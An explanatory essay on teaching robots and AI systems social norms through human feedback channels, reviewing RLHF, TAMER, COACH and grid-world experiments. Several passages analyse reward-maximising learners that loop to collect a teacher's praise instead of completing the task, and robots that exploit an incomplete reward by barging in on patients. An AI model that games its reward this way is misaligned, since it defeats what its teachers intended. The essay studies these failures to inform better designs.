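# Limits of teaching AI systems through a single channel of human feedback

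## Teaching channels and social norms

In machine learning from human feedback, people teach a system what to do instead of defining its goal in advance as a formula. They can reward the system, compare two of its outputs, show it what to do, correct it or tell it a rule. Each of these is a teaching channel. Many learning methods accept only one channel, and some researchers think that one is not enough to teach social and moral norms, which depend on context and which people seldom spell out.

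A supervising nurse might ask a care robot, on its first day in a hospital ward, to take Ms. Jones her medication. Finding Ms. Jones's door open, the robot might roll in without announcing itself. *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots* (Malle, Rosen and colleagues, 2020) describes errands of this kind and includes this among the mistakes a robot could make. The nurse would then have to teach the robot to announce itself before entering, and what it could learn would depend on how she taught it.

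### What each channel carries and leaves out

Suppose she presses a button that gives the robot a reward of minus one. This is evaluative feedback, a judgement of something the learner did, given as a number, a rating, or praise or blame. Learning systems handle it easily because they can be trained to predict the score directly, according to *RLHF-Blender* (2023), which describes a software interface for collecting feedback. From the score, the robot can learn that the visit went badly, but not whether the problem was its speed, the missing announcement, the hour or the doctor standing at the bed, and it has no example of a good visit. Scores also drift, because an absolute rating usually depends on how the learner currently behaves, which serves as a hidden baseline, as Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) note in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A nurse might well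 give plus one to a clumsy entry on Monday and minus one to the same entry on Friday, because by Friday she expects more.

She could instead run the errand herself while the robot watches. She stops at the door, gives her name, waits for an answer and goes in. A demonstration is an example of the desired behaviour performed by the teacher, and it supplies a whole sequence of good actions, which no single score can. Methods that learn from demonstrations generally assume that the teacher acts optimally by her own standards, and *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) makes this assumption explicit. But the robot sees only what she did. It cannot tell from one visit whether she waited because everyone must or because she is polite, and it cannot see what would have happened if she had walked straight in.

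It would be quicker to tell the robot, "Announce yourself before you go in with medication." An instruction states which action to take, or which rule to follow, in a given situation. Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019), in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, observe that a spoken norm always underspecifies both the context and the action. A robot that knows "if C, then A" must still recognise when C holds and choose a particular way of doing A. The medication instruction, for example, doesn't specify whether the rule applies at three in the morning, when Ms. Jones is asleep, or whether a chime counts as an announcement.

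A comparison is a judgement that one of two behaviours or answers is better than the other. For example, the nurse might watch two recorded visits and pick the better one. People find this easier than rating, according to Kaufmann and colleagues. They can also see what each option is being judged against. But each choice carries little information, and a learner can attribute it to the wrong feature. A correction is an improved version of something the learner has just done. The nurse might push the robot back to the threshold, or name the better action. The formal definition in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* requires only that the corrected behaviour be better than the original, so a correction shows a direction of improvement but not how much more improvement is needed.

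Finally, a description, such as "patients' privacy matters more than speed", states what is good or bad in general without naming a particular action to take. One description can cover many cases. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a critical review of language-model training, gives the example of telling a model that jokes aimed at particular professions are inappropriate. The model can generalise from this without a long series of rated jokes, but it still has to work out what to write instead.

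The same mistake can produce different lessons, depending on how the teacher responds. *Social Learning through Interactions with Other Agents* (2024) gives the example of a pupil who adds 18 and 17 and gets 25. The teacher can mark the sum wrong, supply 35, or remark that the pupil forgot to carry the ten. Supplying 35 corrects this sum, but the remark about carrying may also prevent the same mistake in many later sums, provided the pupil understands it.

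### Channels, teachers and storage

If two hundred nurses score a robot with the same button, the robot has two hundred teachers but only one channel of feedback. More teachers can average out the effect of one nurse's moods and reveal disagreement among the staff, but they can't show the robot the correct action, because the button only records scores. A single nurse who states a rule and later scores the robot's visits uses two channels.

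*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes how the standard procedure for training language models on human feedback gathers comparisons from many annotators and condenses them into one scoring function, treating disagreement as noise around a common truth. It shows that, under idealised conditions, this function ranks answers the same way as the Borda count, a voting rule under which an answer scores well if people prefer it, on average, to a randomly drawn rival. How to combine the preferences of people who disagree is a real problem, but it is a problem about teachers and would arise with any channel.

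How a learner stores its lessons is separate from how many teachers or channels it learned from. Hsiung, Rosen and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Reward Functions from a Combination of Demonstration and Evaluative Feedback*, combine two channels in a single reward function. *Norm Learning with Reward Models from Instructive and Evaluative Feedback* also uses one reward function, to represent a set of context-specific norms. Other designs keep an explicit list of norms.

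### Policies, reward functions and three ways to learn them

A policy is the learner's rule for choosing an action in each situation. A reward function assigns a number to each situation and action, and the learner looks for the policy whose total over time is as large as possible. For a course of events $\tau$ that passes through situations $s_h$ with actions $a_h$, the total is

$$R(\tau)=\sum_{h}\gamma^{h}R(s_h,a_h),$$

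where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Made-up numbers for the ward robot show how the reward function determines the best policy. Suppose the robot earns 10 for delivering the medication, loses 4 for entering unannounced and loses 1 for the delay if it waits at the door. Ignoring discounting, barging in earns 6 and announcing itself earns 9, so the best policy is to announce. If nobody thinks to include the penalty for entering unannounced, barging in earns 10 and the robot will do it every time, even though its optimisation is working correctly. Engineers find it hard to write complete reward functions, which is the main reason for learning them from people.

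Imitation learning does not use a reward function. From recorded pairs of situations and actions, the learner learns to produce the teacher's action in similar situations, as a classifier learns to label pictures. It inherits the teacher's limits, and in a situation unlike any in the recordings, it has no knowledge of the teacher's goal to guide it.

Inverse reinforcement learning is meant to supply that account. It infers a reward function under which the observed behaviour would be the best thing to do, then computes a policy from it. The inference is ambiguous, because a reward for announcing oneself and a reward for pausing two seconds at every doorway could both explain the nurse's conduct. The two rewards would lead to different behaviour only in cases she never demonstrated. Kaufmann and colleagues add that the method needs good demonstrations and has difficulty outdoing the demonstrator,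 and that people often don't demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine. For example, a nurse who knows Ms. Jones well may walk in with a wave, but would still want the robot to wait.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the usual name for the procedure that language-model developers took up. Developers start with a model trained on large amounts of text and fine-tune it on example answers, which are demonstrations. Annotators then compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. From their choices the developers fit a reward model, that is, a reward function estimated from human feedback. The common statistical assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that an annotator prefers answer $y$ to answer $y'$ with probability

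$$P(y \succ y')=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(y'))}},$$

where $r$ is the score. Equal scores mean a coin toss. A lead of one point means that the better answer wins about 73% of the time, and a lead of two points about 88%. Fitting adjusts the scores until these probabilities match the recorded choices as well as they can. In the last stage the developers train the language model to produce answers with high scores, less a penalty for drifting far from the fine-tuned model it started as.

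This procedure uses two channels at different stages. Demonstrations shape the starting point, while the reward model, which determines what counts as better from then on, is typically trained only on comparisons. Metz, Lindner and colleagues surveyed 141 papers on the ways people give feedback to learning systems in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024). They call pairwise comparison "just a very limited way to provide feedback" and want the range widened. The term RLHF can cover other kinds of feedback, and Kaufmann and colleagues also use it for corrections, critiques and natural language.

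### Why norms are hard to teach

A norm is a shared expectation in a community that people must, may or must not do certain things in certain circumstances. Malle and colleagues (2019) define it more precisely as an instruction to perform, or not to perform, an action in a context, where enough members of the community follow the instruction and enough of them demand that others follow it too. Queuing for coffee is a norm because people both do it and demand it of each other, whereas putting milk in coffee is only a widespread preference because people don't demand it. Communities often back norms with sanctions, which are visible social responses to a violation, such as a reprimand or a penalty. The definition doesn't require sanctions, since some communities may never have needed one.

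In *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings*, Olson and Forbus (2021) object to requiring that a norm be both widely followed and widely demanded. Cheating is common, for example, though few people would call it permissible. A rule that everyone demands but many break would not count as a norm under that requirement, so they record how often people do something separately from whether people ought to do it. This separation seems right for teaching, because a learner that only watches conduct can see how often people do something but has to guess whether they ought to.

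In the 2020 chapter, Malle and colleagues break the definition of a norm into five parts that a teacher has to convey: a community, a context, an action, a force and a prevalence. Force runs from −1 for the strictest prohibition through 0 for a permission to +1 for the strictest requirement.

The first difficulty is that norms depend on context. In one of their experiments, 80 online participants looked at pictures of scenes such as a library, a beach, a boardroom and a restaurant, and typed what people are supposed to do there or are not allowed to do. The researchers took the ten most widely shared norms of each type for each of eight scenes. Of the 80 requirements, 70 appeared in only one scene, as did 37 of the 80 prohibitions. Low overlap is to be expected between scenes as different as a boardroom and a beach, and rooms in the same ward would share far more norms. The researchers expect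 a patient's room to have many of the same norms whether the patient is alone, with a doctor or with a visitor. The robot has to learn the remaining differences, which depend on details that a teacher may not think to mention.

Prohibitions are hard to learn by observation because people who obey them usually do nothing visible. A robot could watch a well-run hospital ward for a month and see no evidence of the rule against reading patients' charts aloud. Many prohibitions also apply at once, and none of them indicates what to do instead. Malle and colleagues expect human teachers to convey prohibitions less often than requirements, because participants came up with fewer prohibitions and were slower to recognise them.

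Norms also have exceptions and conflict with each other. "Be quiet in a patient's room" gives way when the patient asks a question, and a person may lie to save a life. The 2020 proposal handles such cases by weighting norms by strength and choosing the action that violates them least. It weights efficiency in the same way, so "be efficient" might be a mild requirement of 0.3, which a strong rule about privacy would outweigh. Whoever teaches the system therefore has to convey each rule's weight as well as the rule itself. These weights are specific to a community, and sometimes to one role within it. Malle and colleagues warn that a system using inverse reinforcement learning in a classroom would conclude that the teacher breaks the rules, because the teacher doesn't behave like the students.

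### Whether one channel is enough

People learn a community's norms from several kinds of evidence, and Malle and colleagues describe the limits of each. Explicit statements are direct but rare. Behaviour alone doesn't distinguish norms from desires. On a hot day at the beach, many people eat ice cream and many stand in line for it, but only standing in line follows a norm. Consequences help distinguish the two, since waiting is an inconvenience that people don't usually accept without a reason. Disapproval reveals a prohibition, but only after someone has violated it, which happens less often in more orderly communities. People are rarely praised for ordinary compliance, such as queuing. Learning by trial and error would expose the robot to disapproval more often, but the patients would suffer from its mistakes.

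They conclude that "observation alone will not generate norm-competent agents", and recommend that designers build in a starting set of norms and let the robot refine it through instruction, observation, social reactions and questions. Part of their case rests on the algorithms of 2019 and becomes outdated as algorithms improve. Their argument from missing evidence still holds, because even a better algorithm can't infer a prohibition from behaviour that never occurs.

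Their conclusion is about observation, but the wider claim examined here is that any single channel is too little for teaching norms. Some of the support for this claim comes from how people teach. *Calibrated Human-Robot Teaching* (2023) notes that current frameworks typically rely on one teaching method, although most people mix methods when they are free to. Chi and Malle (2023), in *When People Teach a Robot, They Systematically Choose Their Strategies*, name instructing and evaluating as the two primary strategies people use with each other. A learner that accepts only scores misses whatever its teacher would have put into words.

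The main contrary view is that one channel with enough data is enough. Researchers working on reward modelling more often assume this than defend it, but there are good reasons for it. Halpern and colleagues explain that developers moved from written specifications to learned evaluation because people recognise acceptable behaviour far better than they can formulate it. Developers also expect the reward model to generalise beyond its training examples and capture implicit norms as it does so. Kaufmann and colleagues class critiques, comparisons, improvements and natural language, among others, as primary feedback, meaning that each can train a reward model by itself. Comparisons even avoid the problem with prohibitions, because the nurse can judge barging in on Ms. Jones from two simulated visits on a screen, without anyone actually doing it, and the system can choose the pairs it is least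 certain about.

The disagreement is about why a lesson is missing. If the nurse has simply not yet compared a night visit with a day visit, more comparisons will fill the gap. But if every nurse in the ward always announces herself, the robot can't learn whether she must, even from ten thousand more demonstrations. The claim that one channel is not enough therefore has a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, no amount of data through a given channel will settle some norms, or some facts about their weight and scope. In the weak version, a single channel would eventually be enough, but adding a second would mean fewer labels from the teacher and fewer unannounced visits to patients. Evidence that a robot learns faster with a second channel supports only the weak version.

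## How people teach a robot the norms of a workplace

*Calibrated Human-Robot Teaching* describes an experiment in which participants taught a simulated robot to behave appropriately in a healthcare setting. They could instruct the robot or evaluate an action it proposed, and 89.5% of them used both methods.

Participants changed methods as they watched the robot work, depending on the difficulty of the task, the robot's most recent action and the evidence so far of its progress. In their conference poster, Chi and Malle add that people respond to their own emerging trust in the robot. The mere offer of two methods probably doesn't explain why people mixed them, because someone who tried both out of curiosity would show no such pattern. Teachers might instruct while the robot is struggling and evaluate once it gets most things right. The reverse is also possible, because a robot that has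 mastered the basics may be ready for a subtler rule.

Teaching a robot can also increase people's trust in it. Chi and Malle (2024), in *Interactive Human-Robot Teaching Recovers and Builds Trust, Even With Imperfect Learners*, randomly assigned people to either teach a virtual robot healthcare norms interactively or supervise it as it learned them. Over 15 trials, the robot went from frequent mistakes to near-flawless behaviour. Teachers' trust held up better than supervisors' through the early mistakes, and teachers came to trust the robot more on additional tasks. They also took more of the credit for its improvement, even when it learned slowly. Because the experimenters controlled the robot's behaviour, the study can't show which way of teaching works better. It suggests that taking part raises trust by itself, which would help a nurse stay patient with a slow learner but might also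 make her less watchful when the robot does tasks she never taught it.

A preference for two channels doesn't show that a robot needs both, but a robot built for one will sometimes force its teacher to use that channel when she would rather use the other. A nurse who can only give scores may try to use them to convey an instruction, and the robot will learn the wrong lesson if its designers assumed that scores mean something else. Designers make such assumptions for every channel. Methods for learning from corrections, for example, have relied on three key assumptions to interpret what people do, as Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*.

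### What people mean by a reward

The usual assumption, taken from reinforcement learning, is that a score is a reward to collect. Suppose the nurse is teaching the robot to go down the corridor to Ms. Jones's door. She gives +1 for each step towards the door and −0.5 for each step back, and the errand ends when the robot arrives. From two steps away, a robot that goes straight there earns 2. A robot that steps forward and then back earns 0.5 and can repeat the lap from where it started. If it makes $n$ laps before finishing, it earns $2+0.5n$. Each extra lap raises the total, so a learner that maximises the total never arrives.

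Discounting later rewards prevents this only if the discount is steep. One step from the door, the robot can finish and earn 1, or it can go back and forth for ever and earn

$$-0.5+\gamma-0.5\gamma^2+\gamma^3-\dots=\frac{\gamma-0.5}{1-\gamma^2}.$$

Going back and forth is worth more once $\gamma$ exceeds about 0.82, and at 0.9 it is worth about 2.1. The nurse could fix this by subtracting a full point for each step back, or by rewarding only the arrival. But her original scores make sense as comments on each step, and giving the robot more of them would only add evidence that going back and forth earns more reward.

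In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) studied what people mean by a reward using positive reward cycles, which are loops of actions that earn the learner a net reward. People who think of rewards as incentives should avoid creating these loops, but people who use rewards to signal which actions are right may create them without noticing. Online participants trained virtual dogs on a grid of nine tiles. The dog had to walk four steps along a path to the house without crossing the garden.

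In the first experiment, 39 people scored 24 separate moves, each by a different dog, on a slider that ran from a mild shock to a few treats. The scores from 36 of them contained at least one positive cycle, a loop of moves that returns a dog to its starting point with a positive total score. One loop, three steps along the path and then back through the garden, earned an average of +1.20, on a scale where a single response ran from −1 to +1. Participants might have assumed that scolding hurts a dog more than praise pleases it, in which case the loops wouldn't be rewarding overall. The researchers therefore asked them about the dogs' preferences and used the answers in counting the cycles. For example, 32 of the 39 thought a dog would rather have two scoldings followed by three praises than no feedback at all.

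People might also reward generously at first and withdraw the rewards later, as a good trainer of a reward-maximising animal would. In a second set of experiments, the dog improved on a fixed schedule, whatever the participants did. The same loop still earned +0.67 after two flawless days. In a longer version, it earned an average of 0.19 after seven flawless days, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. The participants did taper their rewards, but slowly, and even then they kept rewarding correct steps along the way.

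The third set is the most informative for machine learning, because here the participants' scores actually trained the learners. In each of three versions, 180 people taught one of six algorithms, which appeared on screen as a dog or, in one version, as a four-year-old boy. Four of the algorithms maximised reward. The other two treated each score as evidence about the behaviour the teacher had in mind. This kind of learner starts with a set of candidate policies, 2,592 of them in one case, and after each score it raises the probability of the policies that would explain the score. In symbols,

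$$P(\pi^*\mid h)\propto P(\pi^*)\prod_i P(f_i\mid s_i,a_i,\pi^*),$$

where $\pi^*$ is the behaviour the teacher wants and $h$ is the history of situations $s_i$, actions $a_i$ and scores $f_i$. Praise for a step makes every policy that includes the step more likely. It gives the learner no reason to go back and collect the praise again.

Participants could teach the whole task to these two learners. They could teach the reward maximisers to stay on the path, but those learners tended to wander along it collecting praise and never enter the house. The algorithms that were better at maximising reward generally did worse at the task. Participants didn't cut their rewards more for the learners that were exploiting them, and in some conditions they gave those learners slightly more reward. All six algorithms could learn the task, since a simulated teacher taught it to each of them by rewarding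 arrival at the house and punishing wrong turns.

This is good evidence that designers should not treat a person's scores as rewards to maximise, but much weaker evidence that robots need a second channel, because the learners that succeeded also received only scores. The task was also simple, with a visible goal and a garden that was always out of bounds. Ho and colleagues add that the two uses of reward coincide when a teacher rewards only a single choice, such as pressing a lever, and that people may mix them in other situations.

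Teachers meant different things by their scores. In the first experiment, one group of 15 participants generally marked each move as right or wrong. Another group of 16 rewarded a dog for stepping onto the path even when it was walking the wrong way, as if to teach "the path is fine" before "go to the house". A learner could find out which kind of teacher it had by walking backwards along the path and seeing how the teacher scored it, or the teacher could tell it directly.

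Studies with physical robots support the same conclusion. *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics* (Akalin and Loutfi, 2021), a survey, credits Thomaz and colleagues with the term "socially guided machine learning", for methods in which a person and a machine interact socially while the machine learns. It notes that human rewards can be much more deliberate than a simple "good" or "bad". It distinguishes feedback on how good the last action was from guidance, which tells the robot what to do, and reports that guidance greatly reduces the number of situations a learner has to explore, especially in larger tasks. It also reports that people reward more than they punish. That would make circling worse, because if a nurse is too reluctant to give the −0.5, the robot earns a full point for each lap.

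People seem to expect the same from those they punish. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) found in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* that people expect a harmless punishment to work as well as a harmful one if it communicates something. A stern look from the nurse could be enough to correct a new colleague, who would ask herself what it was about. Developers similarly have to decide what users' ratings of a chatbot's answers mean.

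### Scores as judgements of an action

A learner can keep to a single channel by predicting how the teacher would judge each action and choosing the one it expects the teacher to rate highest. TAMER, which Knox and Stone introduced in 2009, works this way. According to *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017), TAMER treats each score as an example of how good the preceding action was in its situation. If the robot acts so quickly that the teacher could be reacting to any of several actions, TAMER divides the score among them according to a probability distribution. When choosing an action, it ignores what might follow.

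In the corridor, a robot using TAMER learns that a step forward is worth +1 and a step back −0.5, so it steps forward each time and reaches the door. It ignores the later rewards that made circling attractive and relies on the nurse to consider long-term effects when she scores its actions. If she gives good scores only to actions that bring the robot closer to its goal, it doesn't need to plan ahead.

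Ho and colleagues note that this short-sightedness keeps a learner from generalising usefully to future actions. A robot that has learned only which step the nurse liked in the corridor has no goal to help it work out a detour when someone parks a bed there. Later work added planning to TAMER, but MacGlashan and colleagues point out that the learner then needs a model of its surroundings and special handling for the end of a task.

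TAMER is also built on the assumption that a teacher will give the same action in the same situation the same score throughout training, but teachers don't. For example, the nurse might give +0.6 when the robot merely slows down at a door, and later +1 when it announces itself. After a week of faultless announcements, she is satisfied and gives it only an occasional +0.2. As those small scores accumulate, the robot's estimate of the score for announcing itself can fall below its old estimate for slowing down, and it goes back to merely slowing down. MacGlashan and colleagues report that a physical robot unlearned a behaviour in this way.

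### Scores relative to current behaviour

Trainers often give less feedback as training goes on, possibly because they get bored. Boredom couldn't explain a change from praise to punishment for the same step, so MacGlashan and colleagues looked for one. They had online participants train a virtual dog to reach a yellow tile by the shortest route that avoided some green tiles. In its first two runs, the dog behaved badly, passably or well, depending on the group. In the third run, every dog took the passable route, which avoided the green tiles but was longer than necessary. The researchers compared the scores participants gave the first step of that run, on a scale from −50 to +50.

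People who had watched a bad dog gave this step an average score of +9.8, while those who had watched a passable dog gave it −18.3 and those who had watched a good dog gave it −10.8. People mildly praised the step when it was an improvement and scolded the dog for it otherwise. The drift in ratings mentioned earlier can therefore change a score's sign as well as its size.

The researchers argue that such scores resemble a quantity known as the advantage of an action,

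$$A^{\pi}(s,a)=Q^{\pi}(s,a)-V^{\pi}(s).$$

Here $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected total reward if the learner takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its current policy $\pi$, and $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the expected total reward if it follows $\pi$ from state $s$ onward. The advantage is positive if taking action $a$ has a higher expected reward than following the policy.

The ward robot earned 6 for barging in and 9 for announcing itself and waiting. A third option, knocking without waiting for an answer, would earn 8. When the robot nearly always barges in, knocking has an advantage of about +2, so the nurse praises it. Once the robot nearly always waits, knocking has an advantage of about −1, so she objects to it. Her praise for waiting also fades, because its advantage is now about 0 relative to what the robot usually does. Her feedback would be contradictory under TAMER's assumption, but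 it is consistent if she judges each action against the robot's current behavior.

MacGlashan and colleagues built COACH, short for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans, on this interpretation. In ordinary actor-critic methods, one part of the program chooses actions and another, the critic, estimates whether they went better than expected. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021), a survey, describes how in COACH the human replaces the critic. After an action $a$ in situation $s$ and a score $f$, COACH changes the policy's adjustable parameters $\theta$ by

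$$\Delta\theta=\alpha f\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. A positive score makes the action more likely next time and a negative score makes it less likely. A score of zero changes nothing, so the nurse can fall silent without undoing her work. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) points out that if the trainer can give only −1, 0 or +1, the score merely sets the direction of the change. A teacher with such an interface can't use a larger score to mark a more important lesson.

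The timing of scores is also a problem on a physical robot. People take roughly 0.2 to 0.8 seconds to react, and the TurtleBot on which the researchers tested COACH chose an action every 33 milliseconds, so it would have made 6 to 24 more decisions before a score arrived. COACH applies the score to an action a set number of steps earlier and, with decreasing weight, to the actions before that. The researchers used this method to teach the robot five behaviours with only positive and negative feedback.

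People's scores match the advantage only roughly. If a dog always takes the passable route, taking it again is no better than its usual behavior, so the advantage of that step is zero. Participants who had watched such a dog still gave the step an average score of −18.3. They seem to have judged the dog partly by its past behavior and partly by the route they wanted it to take, a mixture that neither TAMER nor COACH assumes.

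A teacher also can't see a robot's policy and has to guess it from what the robot does. COACH is guaranteed to settle on a policy that no small change could improve, but the guarantee assumes that she guesses well. Showing her the policy might help, but Akalin and Loutfi warn that inexperienced teachers may find it hard to understand.

The guarantee can fail even if the trainer is accurate. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) examined COACH when the trainer scores each action's immediate reward, marks the action as right or wrong, or scores its advantage. COACH can learn inferior behaviour under all three kinds of scoring because it ignores the discount factor and gives late decisions in a task as much weight as early ones. Their variant, E-COACH, reduces the weight of later feedback to match the discount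 factor, and they prove that it converges under all three if the trainer scores consistently.

The repair brings back the problem in the corridor. E-COACH credits each action with the feedback that follows it. If the scores are true advantages, the later ones average out to zero and do no harm. But if the nurse gives a fixed +1 for moving forwards and −0.5 for moving back, the proof by Shah and colleagues implies that E-COACH will learn to maximise the discounted total of her scores, as any reward maximiser would. With a discount factor of 0.9, circling gives the largest total. A robot using TAMER would walk to the door on the same scores, but would misinterpret the scores of a teacher whose praise fades. A designer who knows only that the robot will receive numbers from a person therefore can't choose the right interpretation for every teacher in advance. The robot would have to learn from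 experience how each teacher scores, or the teacher would have to explain it through another channel.

However the robot interprets the nurse's scores, she can only score actions it has tried or proposed. If the robot also accepts instructions, like the learner in *Norm Learning with Reward Models from Instructive and Evaluative Feedback*, she can tell it to pause at the door before its first visit.

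## A simulated robot that learns from instruction and evaluation

Hsiung and colleagues built a learner that accepts both instructions and scores, and tested it in a simulated building. The robot had to reach a goal without passing through prohibited rooms, which stood in for the norms of a place like a hospital. The building was a five-by-ten grid of cells in five colours, with one colour marking the goal and others marking cells to avoid. The robot could predict where each move would take it, but it did not know what any colour was worth to its teacher. The teacher also named the right move for a single cell, which is instruction, although the paper's title calls it demonstration.

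### From feedback to a policy

The robot keeps five numbers, one for each colour, as its estimate of the reward for entering a cell of that colour. From these numbers, written $w$, it plans ahead and computes $Q_w(s,a)$, the total discounted reward it expects if it makes move $a$ in cell $s$. It then chooses its moves at random, with probabilities

$$\pi(a\mid s;w)=\frac{e^{Q_w(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{Q_w(s,b)}}.$$

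A move worth one point more than another is about 2.7 times as likely. The probabilities change smoothly with the five numbers, so the program can calculate how a small change in a colour's worth would affect the probability of any move. When the teacher reacts to a move, the robot adjusts the five numbers to make its policy fit the reaction better, then plans again.

There is one rule of adjustment for each channel. An instruction names the right move $a_f$ for a cell $s$. The robot stores it in a list $B$ with the earlier instructions and changes $w$ to increase the joint probability of all the named moves,

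$$\prod_{(a_f,s)\in B}\pi(a_f\mid s;w).$$

When the robot receives a score $f$ for the move $a$ it has just made, it changes $w$ to reduce $-f\log\pi(a\mid s;w)$. As in COACH, the score's sign determines the direction of the change and its magnitude determines the strength.

Unlike COACH, which adjusts the policy directly, this robot adjusts the value it assigns to each colour. If the teacher scolds it for entering one red cell, it lowers the value of red cells everywhere, including in parts of the building it has never visited. It also doesn't collect the teacher's scores as rewards, so it gains nothing by walking in circles to earn more praise.

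Under these formulas, an instruction pushes the policy in the same direction as a score of +1 for the named move. But the teacher can name a move the robot didn't make, which matters most when the robot almost always makes the same bad move. Suppose the ward robot barges in with a probability of 97% and does each of three other things, one of them announcing itself, with a probability of 1%. For simplicity, suppose also that it can adjust the worth of each action separately. A score of −1 for barging in lowers the worth of barging in by 0.03 and raises the worth of announcing by 0.01, in units of the learning step. An instruction to announce itself raises the worth of announcing by 0.99 and lowers that of barging in by 0.97, so it closes the gap between the two about fifty times as fast as the score does.

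Najar, Sigaud and Chetouani (2020), in *Interactively Shaping Robot Behaviour with Unlabeled Human Instructions*, predict this weakness for COACH. They expect that once the policy is almost certain to choose an action, the teacher's scores will have little effect on it, making the policy harder to correct.

### What one instruction or one verdict conveys

Suppose the ward robot reaches a crossing of four corridors and has no idea which one is correct. Identifying the correct corridor among four equally likely ones takes $\log_2 4=2$ bits of information, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. If the nurse says "left", she supplies both bits at once.

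If she can only call its choices right or wrong, the robot has to pick a corridor at random and wait for her verdict. With probability 1/4 the verdict is "right", which settles the matter and is worth 2 bits. With probability 3/4 it is "wrong", which leaves three possibilities and is worth only $\log_2(4/3)\approx 0.415$ bits. On average, a verdict is worth

$$\tfrac14\cdot 2+\tfrac34\cdot 0.415\approx 0.81\text{ bits}.$$

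On average, a robot that never repeats a mistake needs 2.25 verdicts to identify the right corridor and makes 1.5 wrong turns before taking it. So far, the second channel only saves time and reduces mistakes.

But norms often permit several actions. Suppose the nurse doesn't mind which way the robot goes as long as it keeps out of certain corridors, such as one that runs through an isolation unit. The robot then has four facts to learn, one for each corridor. It learns from "Go left" that the left corridor is permitted. The other three could each be permitted or forbidden, which leaves eight combinations. If she keeps saying "Go left" because that is her usual route, the robot can't rule out any of the eight. A verdict on a corridor establishes whether it is forbidden, so the robot could learn the rest from three verdicts.

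The two channels are therefore not equally limited. The robot could learn all four facts from scores alone, but only by trying the forbidden corridors or at least proposing them, whereas it would never learn which corridors are forbidden from instructions of this kind alone. The nurse could say "never go through the isolation unit", but the learner built by Hsiung and colleagues cannot accept a prohibition as an instruction. It can only raise the probability of a named move. Because the probabilities in a cell add up to one, this lowers the combined probability of the other moves, whether they are forbidden or acceptable.

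Scheutz and Little, in *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish obligatory actions from permitted ones. Their learner uses expert demonstrations to infer which actions might be obligatory or permitted in certain states, and then has to take those it has learned are obligatory. This would help at the crossing if an expert demonstrated more than one permitted corridor, but a corridor that nobody took could still be either forbidden or merely unpopular.

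The robot can use planning to infer some of what an instruction leaves out. Suppose reaching the goal adds 10 to the robot's score, each plain cell subtracts 1, and a red cell lies directly between the robot and the goal. Going through the red cell scores $10+r$, where $r$ is the unknown value of red, and going around it through three plain cells scores 7. If the teacher tells the robot to go around, and she is choosing the best route, then $r$ must be less than −3. A detour is therefore evidence of a prohibition, because the teacher would not choose the extra plain cells unless entering red were worse. When the best route would avoid red cells anyway, the robot can learn little or nothing about red from her instructions.

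### What the grid test found

Hsiung and colleagues used modelled teachers, which are programs that are given the right behaviour and produce feedback by a fixed rule. The researchers repeated the training with 50 random seeds. To measure what the robot had learned, they let it follow its preferred moves from each of the 50 cells, counted the norm violations on the way, and checked whether it reached the goal within 50 moves.

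In the test of mixed teaching, the simulated teacher chose at random at each step whether to instruct or score. An instruction gave the move the robot should have made. A score ranked the robot's latest move assuming the robot would behave perfectly from then on, with an extra penalty if the move itself broke a norm. The researchers tried seven mixtures, from instructions only to scores only.

Mixed teaching produced robots that usually reached the goal and committed very few violations. More instruction tended to keep violations low, and more evaluation tended to raise the success rate. A mixture of 70% instruction and 30% evaluation appeared to be the best compromise, but the researchers describe the effect of the proportions as modest.

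Instruction was better at preventing violations, even though evaluation revealed the forbidden corridors at the crossing. The paper doesn't explain this pattern, but detours are a plausible reason. A teacher that always names the best move will steer the robot around prohibited cells, and with only five colours to learn, a few such detours may be enough. A hospital has far more features, so a robot there would see fewer informative detours for each one.

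The result only weakly supports the claim that a robot needs two channels. Scores alone already led forward-looking robots to behave appropriately if the teacher ranked moves in the way just described. The paper concludes that robots "benefit the most" from a combination, which fairly describes the compromise between the two measures, but a single well-designed channel could have achieved everything in the grid.

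The kind of score made a larger difference than the mixture. In another test, the modelled teacher scored each move by its advantage over the robot's current behaviour, counting consequences far into the future. Robots that also gave weight to the future reached the goal but committed many violations. Short-sighted robots committed few violations but hardly ever reached the goal.

A hypothetical example shows how such scores can mislead. Suppose the robot tends to wander, so its current behaviour is worth only 2 from where it stands. Entering a nearby prohibited cell gives a reward of $-4$, but the robot nearly always finds the goal from there, so that position is worth 9. The advantage of entering the cell is $-4+9-2=+3$. The teacher gives a positive score because the move is good overall. The robot, however, treats the score as feedback on the move alone, and it can make that move more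 likely only by changing its estimates of what the colours are worth. It may well lower its estimate of the penalty for the prohibited colour.

Hsiung and colleagues trace the problem to this mismatch between what the teacher's scores take into account and how the robot interprets them. The scores that worked well judged only the robot's latest move, regardless of its usual behavior. This is a problem for using the method with people, because MacGlashan and colleagues found that people's scores depend on how the learner has been behaving. The mixed teachers used only the kind of score that worked well, so the test can't show whether adding instructions would make up for the problems with the other kind.

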